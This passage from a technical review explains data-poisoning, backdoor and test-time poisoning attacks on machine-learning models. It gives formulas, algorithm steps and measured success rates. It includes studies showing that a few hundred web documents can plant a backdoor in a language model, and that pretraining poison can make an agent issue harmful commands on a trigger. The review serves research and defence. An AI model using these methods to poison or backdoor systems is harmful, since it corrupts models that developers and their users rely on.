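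They did not change any labels. A training photograph of a dog kept the label "dog" and still looked like a dog. Poisoning therefore does not require control of labels, so the lack of labels in Wu and colleagues' attack does not by itself distinguish it from poisoning.

The 57% figure comes from a setting that favoured the attacker. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features and has a single best solution, as the derivation above requires. The training set was also small, and they expected the attack to be harder with a larger one. Their attacker knew the network, the training data and the test photograph, and could edit images already in the training set.

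Koh and Liang kept each change so small that the image had the same 8-bit representation as before. Nobody could see the changes, but saving the photograph as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. An attacker who can only upload such files would need to make somewhat larger changes.

### Influence estimates in deep networks

Influence functions have been less accurate for larger networks. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the real effect of removing a training example. The two matched closely for logistic regression, and their correlation was 0.86 for a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined those experiments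 in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a neural network before then. It also assumes that the developer retrains from the existing parameters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies both assumptions as large sources of error. When Koh and Liang checked their estimates on the convolutional network, they retrained it from the existing parameters, so that check did not test how well the estimates predict the result of training from scratch.

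The real effect of one example can also be too small to see. Training the same network twice, with different random starting points and a different order of examples, produces somewhat different models. In experiments with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this variation hid the effect of removing one example unless the results were averaged over a very large number of training runs.

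Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on language models. They trained one model on a full collection of texts and another on the same collection without the texts that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether the texts they had left out received high influence scores. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

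These results make influence functions a poor guide to which data a large model's answer came from, but they give less reason to dismiss the risk of poisoning. Koh and Liang counted an attack as successful only if retraining the model actually flipped the prediction, so their results do not depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. Attackers also have other methods, some of which use no gradients.

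### Clean-label poisoning

An attacker who uploads a photograph for somebody else to label has to make a poison that looks right to that person. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a way to do this through the network's features, the numbers from which its last layer picks a class. The attacker starts with a photograph of a frog, $x_b$, and a photograph of a plane, $x_t$, that they want the model to call a frog. They then search for a poison $x_p$ that minimizes

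$$\|\phi(x_p) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \|x_p - x_b\|^2$$

where $\phi$ gives an image's features and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the original frog. The poison still looks like a frog, so an honest labeller calls it one, but its features are close to those of the plane. When the developer trains on it, the model moves its boundary to put those features on the frogs' side, and, as *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains, the nearby plane ends up there as well. The attacker never touches the photograph of the plane, but must know in advance which photograph it will be.

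The method is easiest when the attacker has the network that computes the features and the developer does not retrain it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the method as reliable for white-box models. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change during training, and the poison's features may drift away from the plane's. In this setting, one successful attack in *Poison Frogs!* used 50 poisoned frog images, each with a faint copy of the plane blended in, and the images did not always look clean. Vassilev and colleagues report that later attackers optimized their poison against several surrogate models at once to make it more likely to work on a network they did not have.

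### Backdoors

The trigger for a backdoor might be a small sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a piece of text. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds training examples in which the trigger occurs together with the behaviour they want, and the model learns to associate the two. The developer's usual tests are unlikely to reveal it because they do not contain the trigger. Presenting the trigger at deployment looks like evasion, but an evasion attacker exploits a weakness the model already had, while a backdoor attacker created the weakness earlier. (Researchers have also tried to produce backdoor-like behaviour in deployed models through test inputs alone.)

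### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

Much of the recent work on poisoning concerns large language models. Developers first train these on huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to get text into the training set without breaking into the developer's systems.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion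 parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

Souly and colleagues hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. They trained every combination three times, 72 models in total.

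The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller models made little difference.

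The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training in which developers teach the model how to respond to requests. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

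This is good evidence against measuring poison as a percentage of the training data, at least in this range of sizes. It is weaker evidence that 250 documents would compromise a commercial product, because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive later stages of training. In an experiment with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more harmful behaviours.

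Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both of the untested points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data in the later stages to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command whenever it met a trigger. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

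When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter agent. It worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on the target's computer, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to insert. A natural trigger is more worrying because the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. Larger models were also more vulnerable. The natural trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

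However, 0.1% of this training set was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with 250 documents. The two studies differ in the backdoor's behaviour, the later training and the measure of success, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most. It does suggest that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor measured straight after pretraining, and that a harmful one in a finished product may need many more.

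### Getting data into the training set

Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting any particular document into the training set already limited poisoners more than the number of documents they could insert. Developers collect only part of the web and then filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to insert text by commenting on other people's web pages would reach the final training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents has to post on about 190,000 pages. The paper's own range, which allows for lower odds, is 100,000 to 1 million pages, and it describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

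Image datasets can be easier for an attacker to reach. Some are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures, and whoever takes over an address can change the picture there after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

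Vassilev and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, because it makes the model worse overall. Developers can also try to clean the data before training. One early method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training set. Other methods look for outliers, or train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Checking features may expose some clean-label attacks. In Koh and Liang's experiment, the altered photographs moved less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full distance when measured in features.

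Backdoors are harder to filter out of web text because a few hundred poisoned documents that get past the filter may be enough to plant one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop the damage even if the backdoor stays in the model.

The developer has an advantage in timing. Anthropic points out that the attacker must choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer has less time for these checks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that attackers can also poison classifiers that retrain on data collected during use, especially if some or all of the retraining data is unlabelled.

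## How can one user's unlabelled input change the answers given to others?

In test-time adaptation, an attacker's input can affect other people's answers by changing the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal values. This usually affects only inputs in the same batch. The attacker's input can also change some of the network's parameters, and that change carries over to inputs that arrive later.

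### Why developers let a deployed model adapt

The usual reason is distribution shift. Researchers study it with CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which contain standard test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.0% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58.1% with the most severe glass blur and to 19.2% with the most severe contrast corruption, not far above the 10% that guessing would give.

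A developer can add foggy and blurred pictures to the training set, but cannot foresee every condition. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) give several reasons for adapting the model during deployment instead. Privacy or commercial restrictions may prevent whoever runs the model from having the training data, and reprocessing that data may take too much computation. Without adaptation, the model may be too inaccurate to be useful. Users also cannot wait for someone to label the new inputs.

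Adaptation can greatly reduce error. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% without adaptation. Recomputing the network's internal statistics reduced it to 17.3%, and their own method, TENT, which also updates some of the parameters, reduced it to 14.3%. The methods could adapt to the whole test set before giving their final answers. But adaptation can also increase error, even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

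An attacker can exploit test-time adaptation if several people share the same model, as in the classification service that Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) describe in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*.

### Recomputing the batch normalization statistics

Each layer of a network turns its input into numbers called activations. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations so that they stay in a convenient range. For each channel (roughly, each kind of feature that a layer computes), the batch normalization layer turns an activation $z$ into

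$$z' = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel's activations, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A frozen model takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training data. Test-time batch normalization, one of the simplest forms of TTA, computes them from the current batch.

A toy model with one channel, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ shows why this helps. It answers "class A" if the normalized value is above 0 and "class B" otherwise. The training activations had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four benign inputs arrive with activations −1, −1, 1 and 1. These also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so both kinds of model put the first two in class B and the last two in class A.

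If fog adds 3 to every activation, the activations become 2, 2, 4 and 4, and the frozen model puts all four inputs in class A. The adapting model computes a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, recovers the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and gives the same answers as before.

An attacker can use the same calculation to do harm. Take the four benign inputs without fog, and let the attacker submit a fifth with an activation of 9. The new statistics are

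$$\mu = \frac{-1-1+1+1+9}{5} = 1.8, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(2.8)^2 + 2(0.8)^2 + (7.2)^2}{5}} \approx 3.71$$

The two benign inputs with activation 1 now have a normalized value of $(1 - 1.8)/3.71 \approx -0.22$, so the model puts them in class B. The inputs themselves are unchanged, and a frozen model would still put them in class A. The mean rises in the same way whether fog raises every activation a little or one input has a very large activation.

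The attacker can also manipulate the standard deviation. If they submit two inputs with activations of 9 and −9, the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to about 5.3, and the benign 1s shrink to 0.19. This would change answers in a model that required a value above 0.5 for class A, but not in the toy model, whose threshold is 0.

In a larger batch, each input has less effect on the mean. To move the mean past 1 in a batch of 200 whose other activations average zero, one malicious input would need an activation above 200, and ten would need more than 20 each. The attacker also controls only the pixels and can't set activations directly. But a real network has many channels and many batch normalization layers. Wu and colleagues point out that changing some inputs affects the statistics layer by layer, so small shifts can build up on the way to the output.

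The gradient of a victim's prediction with respect to the attacker's pixels, which is zero on a frozen model, is not zero here. Write $\bar z_i$ for the victim's normalized value and $\bar z_j$ for the attacker's, in a batch of $n$ inputs. The victim's value changes with the attacker's activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar z_i}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{1}{n\sigma}\left(1 + \bar z_i \bar z_j\right)$$

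The 1 in the brackets comes from the change in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation. In the example above, the rate is about −0.03, so raising the attacker's activation from 9 would push the victim's value further below zero. Wu and colleagues derive this gradient in an appendix. (They print the second term with the opposite sign, which appears to be a slip.)

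### Updating parameters without labels

Ordinary training needs labels to compute a loss. TENT uses the entropy of the model's predictions instead:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0.06 for 99% and 1%. Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions were more often correct and that more severe corruption came with higher entropy, so they used entropy as a stand-in for error.

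TENT computes the average entropy over the batch and takes a gradient step to lower it:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta \frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

Tent changes only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues let it update every parameter, the adapted model never did better than the unadapted one.

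Minimizing the entropy of one prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. TENT avoids this by optimizing over a whole batch, using parameters that all the inputs share. This sharing also lets one user's input change the parameters the model uses for everyone else.

Other methods use pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, the model takes its own most likely class as the label and then lowers the cross-entropy loss on that label. A softer version uses the full set of predicted probabilities as the label. Since the model's guesses are sometimes wrong, robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to mistaken labels:

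$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the pseudo-label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Cong and colleagues use $q = 0.8$, so this loss cannot exceed 1.25, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

A second toy model shows how learning of this kind can go wrong. The probability of class A is the logistic function of $\bar z + \beta$, where $\beta$ starts at 0. The normalized values stay fixed, so only $\beta$ changes. One user's input has $\bar z = 0.1$, so the model puts it in class A with probability 52%. The attacker submits two inputs with $\bar z = -1.5$, which the model puts in class B with probability 82%.

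Lowering $\beta$ would make the model more confident about the attacker's two inputs and less confident about the user's one. The attacker's inputs outweigh the user's in the average gradient, which is 0.14. With a step size of 1, $\beta$ falls to −0.14. The next user whose input has $\bar z = 0.1$ gets a score of −0.04 and the answer "class B".

That step size is unrealistically large. Wu and colleagues used 0.001, so an attacker would normally need many batches to cause such a large change. In this example, the attacker's inputs need not look strange, because genuine members of class B would push $\beta$ in the same direction. Su and colleagues warn that poisoned inputs concentrated in one class can make a model collapse into predicting that class, unless the adaptation method includes a constraint that keeps predictions diverse.

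### What lasts for one batch and what carries over

Test-time batch normalization discards the old statistics whenever a new batch arrives. To affect a particular person's answer through these statistics, an attacker must therefore get an input into that person's batch. Updated scales and shifts, however, stay in the model and become the starting point for the next batch.

Whether an update can affect the current batch also depends on when the model predicts. By default, TENT predicts with the new statistics but the old scales and shifts, then updates the scales and shifts, so the parameter update cannot affect the current batch's predictions. Wang and colleagues chose this order to avoid running the batch through the network twice. In the loop Wu and colleagues describe, the model makes both changes before it predicts, so either one can harm people whose inputs are in the same batch.

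Some methods adapt to one image at a time. Test-time training (TTT) gives the model an extra task that needs no human labels, which is to tell whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. When a new image arrives, TTT improves the model's performance on this task by updating the layers that the task shares with the main classifier. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA) makes 64 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated versions of the image, computes their statistics and mixes these into a running average:

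$$\hat\mu_t = (1 - w_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + w_t\,\mu_t$$

with the same rule for the variance. In the settings that Cong and colleagues used, the weight $w_t$ starts at about 10% and declines towards 0.5%.

With a running average, a change in the statistics can outlast the input that caused it. In the first toy model, the benign inputs have activations of −1 and 1. If that model uses DUA and an attacker sends two images in a row whose versions have an average activation of 9, the running mean rises from 0 to 0.89 and then to 1.65. An input with an activation of 1 now falls below the mean and into class B, although the attacker's images are gone. If the images that follow have an average activation of 0, it takes seven of them to bring the mean back below 1. DUA normally adapts on a few inputs and then freezes the model, so an attacker who sends images just before the freeze could do damage that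 later images can't undo.

Single-image methods prevent one input from affecting the answers to others only if the model returns to its original state after every image. Wu and colleagues leave these methods out of their study, partly on the grounds that they make an independent prediction for each input. The offline version of test-time training (TTT) does reset the model, but Cong and colleagues attack the online version, which keeps its updates and generally performs much better.

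| Method | What adapts | Can an input affect others in its batch? | Can it affect later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time batch normalization | Statistics | Yes | No |
| TENT, default order | Statistics, scales and shifts | Yes, through the statistics | Yes, through the scales and shifts |
| TENT, adapting before it predicts | Statistics, scales and shifts | Yes, through both | Yes, through the scales and shifts |
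| DUA | Running average of the statistics | No, one image at a time | Yes |
| TTT, online | Layers shared with the rotation task | No, one image at a time | Yes |
| TTT, offline | The same layers, reset each time | No, one image at a time | No |

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues call their attack the Distribution Invading Attack. They divide the model's parameters into the part that the adaptation method updates by gradient, $\theta_A$, the batch normalization statistics, $\theta_B$, and everything else, $\theta_F$, which stays fixed. The batch $X$ consists of the attacker's images $X_{mal}$ and the benign images $X_{ben}$. The attacker solves

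$$\min_{X_{mal}} \; L_{atk}(\theta^*(X)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X) = \theta_A^* \cup \theta_B' \cup \theta_F$$

with

$$\theta_B' = \{\mu(X), \sigma^2(X)\}, \qquad \theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}(X; \theta_A, \theta_B', \theta_F)$$

$L_{TTA}$ is the adaptation method's own loss, such as entropy, and $L_{atk}$ measures how far the attacker is from their goal.

This is a bilevel problem, like the one a data poisoner faces, but the inner part is far easier to handle than a whole training run. Most TTA methods take a single gradient step, $\theta_A' = \theta_A - \eta \nabla_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}$. The attacker can differentiate that step directly:

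$$\frac{d\theta_A'}{dX_{mal}} = -\eta \, \nabla_{X_{mal}} \nabla_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}$$

The attacker chooses $L_{atk}$ to suit one of three objectives, where $\ell$ is cross-entropy loss:

- In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a victim's image $x_v$ and a wrong label $y'$, and minimizes $\ell(f(x_v; \theta^*), y')$.
- In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker minimizes $-\ell(f(X_{ben}; \theta^*), y_{ben})$, which makes the loss on all the benign images as large as possible.
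- In a stealthy targeted attack, the attacker adds a penalty $\omega \, \ell(f(X_{rest}; \theta^*), y_{rest})$ to the targeted loss, where $X_{rest}$ is the benign images other than the victim's. A larger $\omega$ puts more weight on keeping the other answers correct.

An attacker might want the penalty because a batch full of wrong answers could attract attention. In the first toy model, moving the mean far enough to flip one of the benign 1s also flipped the other.

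Although the attacker supplies no labels, the indiscriminate and stealthy objectives use the correct labels ($y_{ben}$ and $y_{rest}$) of other people's images. Those images arrive unlabelled, so a real attacker would have to label them or rely on another classifier's predictions.

To find the malicious images, the attacker starts with ordinary pictures and a change $\delta$ of zero, then repeats these steps:

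1. Add $\delta$ to the attacker's pictures and put them in a batch with the benign images.
2. Run the batch through the network and compute its batch normalization statistics, $\theta_B'$.
3. As an option, take the adaptation method's gradient step to get $\theta_A'$. Otherwise keep the existing $\theta_A$.
4. Classify the benign images with the resulting model and compute the attack loss.
5. Find the gradient of that loss with respect to the attacker's pixels, and update $\delta \leftarrow \Pi(\delta - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L_{atk}))$.

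This attack also uses projected gradient descent. Wu and colleagues ran 500 steps, each moving a pixel by 1/255 of its range. In most experiments, the projection only kept pixels within the valid range, so a pixel could go from black to white in about half the steps. They argue that the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small, because the victim's image stays untouched. If someone might inspect the inputs, the attacker can limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255 of its range.

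### Why the attack can ignore the parameter update

Wu and colleagues skip step 3 in most of their experiments and treat $\theta_A'$ as equal to $\theta_A$, which turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary one. The approximation is reasonable because the adaptation method takes only one short step per batch. The statistics do change completely with every batch, but the attacker can compute them in a single pass through the network, without any inner optimization.

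Leaving the model's update out of the attack's calculation usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, and including it took about ten times as long. This approximation gets worse when the model adapts more. On ImageNet-C, with five malicious images in a batch of 200, the approximate attack succeeded in 75.7% of attempts against TENT at the usual step size and in 52.0% at a step size five times larger. With 20 malicious images, it succeeded every time at both step sizes.

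An attacker who skips the update also does not need to know which adaptation method the developer chose. $L_{TTA}$ appears only in step 3, so the same malicious images can be used against TENT, pseudo-labelling or plain test-time batch normalization. The attacker still has to assume that the model recomputes its statistics, but that is a fairly safe assumption for these methods. When Wu and colleagues made the methods that also update parameters use the training statistics instead, accuracy on corrupted images fell by roughly 15% to 50%. If a network has no batch normalization layers, the attacker has to include step 3, and so needs to know the method.

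With this shortcut, the attacker never optimizes for lasting damage. Su and colleagues argue that malicious images made this way may suit the statistics of one batch but do little to corrupt the adaptation process. That seems right, because the calculation leaves out the update. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to people who arrive later, though not about the risk to people in the same batch.

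### Poisoning a model without seeing the other inputs

Cong and colleagues published a different attack in the same year, in which the attacker cannot see the target model's parameters, its answers or anyone else's inputs, and so cannot compute a loss on a victim's image. The attacker does know which adaptation method the model uses, and has some data similar to its training data, which they use to train a surrogate model. To attack networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers trained a surrogate with a different architecture on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size.

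To attack TENT, the attacker takes an ordinary picture $x$ and looks for the change that makes the surrogate $f_s$ as uncertain as possible about it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; H(f_s(x + \delta)) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 32/255 and took 200 gradient steps, randomly resizing the picture along the way so that the change would not depend too closely on the surrogate. The same pictures also work against RPL, because raising the entropy lowers the probability of the pseudo-label and so raises RPL's loss.

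This objective does not include a specific victim. The attacker makes pictures that harm the model when it adapts to them, so they can lower its accuracy in general but cannot choose whose answer to change or what it becomes.

Su and colleagues explain the attack by saying that high-entropy inputs cause large updates in methods such as TENT and RPL. For TENT, updates grow with entropy only up to a point. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the model's score is about 0.007 when the model is 99.9% confident and 0.22 when it is 80% confident, but exactly 0 when the two classes are tied. The largest updates come from inputs on which the model is fairly unsure but still leans towards one class. An attacker who maximizes entropy on a surrogate is unlikely to produce an exact tie on the target, so the method can still work. Cong and colleagues found that their poisoned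 pictures had higher losses on the target models than benign ones.

A large update is not necessarily harmful. Lowering the entropy pushes the model towards whichever class is slightly ahead, and Su and colleagues point out that maximizing entropy does not guarantee that this class is wrong. Even without an attacker, though, adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the paper introducing EATA, a successor to TENT, gave evidence of this. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates the model only with inputs whose entropy is below a set threshold.

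Attacks on the other methods use different poison. For TTT, the attacker changes a picture so that the surrogate gets its rotation wrong at all four angles, which teaches the shared layers the wrong features. DUA has no loss to attack, so the attacker adds random noise to a picture, which requires no surrogate. The noise changes the picture's statistics, which DUA then mixes into its running average.

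In their main experiments on TENT, Cong and colleagues fed the model whole batches of poisoned pictures, then measured its accuracy on separate benign ones. TENT computed the statistics for the benign pictures from those pictures alone, so the poison could affect their predictions only through the scales and shifts that TENT had adjusted on the earlier batches. The experiments therefore test the lasting damage that the shortcut of Wu and colleagues leaves out.

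How long the damage lasts depends on the inputs that follow. In one test on DUA, Cong and colleagues sent 500 benign images and 500 poisoned ones, then measured accuracy on blurred pictures. Accuracy was 44.4% when the poisoned images came last and 66.2% when they were followed by the benign images, which largely undid the attack.

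## How well do test-time poisoning attacks work, and what do they assume?

On standard image datasets, a few malicious inputs can reliably change the model's prediction for a chosen input in the same batch. Attacks that rely on lasting changes to the model's parameters are less consistent, since they ruin simple adaptation methods such as TENT but barely affect some newer ones. Researchers disagree about how much the worst results depend on assuming that the attacker knows more than a real one would.

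### An attacker who sees the whole batch

Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who has the model's current parameters and can read everyone else's inputs. They attacked six adaptation methods: test-time batch normalization, TENT and four that learn from pseudo-labels. Each batch held 200 images corrupted at level 3 of 5. In each trial they picked a benign image and a wrong label at random. They ran 750 trials on each CIFAR dataset and 375 on ImageNet-C.

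| Collection | Malicious inputs out of 200 | Success rate, test-time batch normalization | Success rate, other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2–25.3% |
| | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7–49.5% |
| | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1–32.1% |
| | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6–87.3% |
| | 40 | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9–75.7% |
| | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8–98.7% |
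| | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Ten malicious inputs succeeded at least 92.8% of the time on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. This could be because ImageNet pictures have far more pixels for the attacker to change, or because the network is deeper. Neither difference explains why the attack succeeded more often on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C, since the pictures are the same size and Wu and colleagues used the same architecture for both. The CIFAR-100-C model makes more mistakes without an attack (35% against 11% for the CIFAR-10-C model), so its correct answers may be easier to overturn.

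Wu and colleagues suspect that having more batch normalization layers also makes a network more vulnerable, since each layer gives the attacker another chance to shift the statistics. With 40 malicious inputs on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on test-time batch normalization succeeded 92.8% of the time against a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% of the time against one with 16.

The indiscriminate attack also did a lot of damage. With recomputed statistics, 20 malicious inputs in a batch of 200 raised the error on the benign ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%. That is about 56 more wrong answers among 180 images, or nearly three for each malicious input. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious inputs raised the error from 10.7% to 28.0%, or about 28 more wrong answers among 160 images.

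The stealthy version of Wu and colleagues' targeted attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious inputs. Accuracy on the other images fell by only about two percentage points.

The malicious images need not look strange either. On ImageNet-C, five images with changes of at most 32/255 per pixel did about as well as five with no limit. At 8/255, where the changes are almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 images to succeed nearly every time. Wu and colleagues also optimized artificial snow and fog so that the malicious images would blend into a batch of snowy or foggy ones. Against models with recomputed statistics, attacks with 20 of these images succeeded 64% of the time with snow and 84% with fog.

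Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might struggle to get the other people's images, and suggest using similar pictures from the internet instead. They leave this to future work, along with attacks on models whose parameters are secret.

### An attacker who sees only their own inputs

Cong and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access, who could not see the target's parameters, its outputs or anyone else's inputs. Even so, ten poisoned inputs cut one model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

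That result concerns DUA on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, apparently with a ResNet-50. In their introduction, Cong and colleagues attribute the drop to TTT, but their TTT models for CIFAR-100 started at 71.4% and 65.2%, and only the ordinary ResNet-50 started at 76.2%. Ten noisy pictures can lower accuracy this much because, with their settings, the first ten images make up about 55% of DUA's running average of the statistics.

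TTT was also easy to damage. On CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, one network had an accuracy of 61.9% without adaptation. With TTT, its accuracy was 30.9% after 50 poisoned inputs and 27.0% after 100. Cong and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to how much of the network TTT updates.

An attacker who can ruin a DUA model with ten poisoned pictures might need thousands to do moderate harm to a TENT model. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned pictures, 8,000 in all, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and using TENT lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on foggy pictures and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. With RPL, it lost 7.7 and 10.1 points.

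Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed benign and poisoned inputs. When about 20% of the stream was poisoned, TENT's accuracy fell by between 2.9 points on uncorrupted pictures and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones. TTT's accuracy on uncorrupted pictures was 93.4% with no poison, 88.5% when half the stream was poisoned and 86.6% when four-fifths was.

Benign inputs that arrive before the poison give little protection. In one test, 5,000 benign pictures improved a TTT model's accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then reduced it by 22.6 points. Benign inputs that arrive afterwards help more. A DUA model that had received 20 poisoned pictures recovered to 64.5% accuracy on blurred pictures after 100 benign ones, compared with 58.1% for the frozen network. Cong and colleagues regard this recovery as inevitable with their attacks and leave attacks that do permanent damage to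 later work.

Some of the harm might have happened without an attacker, because a model can adapt to the wrong conditions by accident. To check this, Cong and colleagues adapted models on one kind of corruption and tested them on another. This mismatch raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, but the poisoned inputs lowered accuracy every time, and by more than the mismatch did.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

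Su and colleagues argue that both studies may overstate the risk. The model adapts on the provider's servers, so an outsider may know the public model it started from but not its current parameters. Users of a cloud service normally can't read each other's inputs. An attacker who sends many queries while designing the poison could be detected, so every query should count towards the attacker's budget. Studies also shouldn't assume that the attacker can fill the whole stream or send all the poison before anyone else's inputs arrive.

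The objection about other people's inputs is serious for the attack by Wu and colleagues, which uses those inputs at every step. The objection about queries is less convincing, because an attacker who has the current parameters can do all the optimization on their own copy. The objection to sending all the poison first applies to the main experiments by Cong and colleagues, but not to their mixed streams, where the losses were smaller.

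Su and colleagues then designed an attack that follows the rules they had set. The attacker knows the model's architecture and starting parameters, and sees the service's outputs only for their own inputs.

To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate starts as a copy of the public model. Each time the attacker submits a set of poisoned pictures $B_a$, they compare the probabilities that the service returns with those from the surrogate, and adjust the surrogate to reduce

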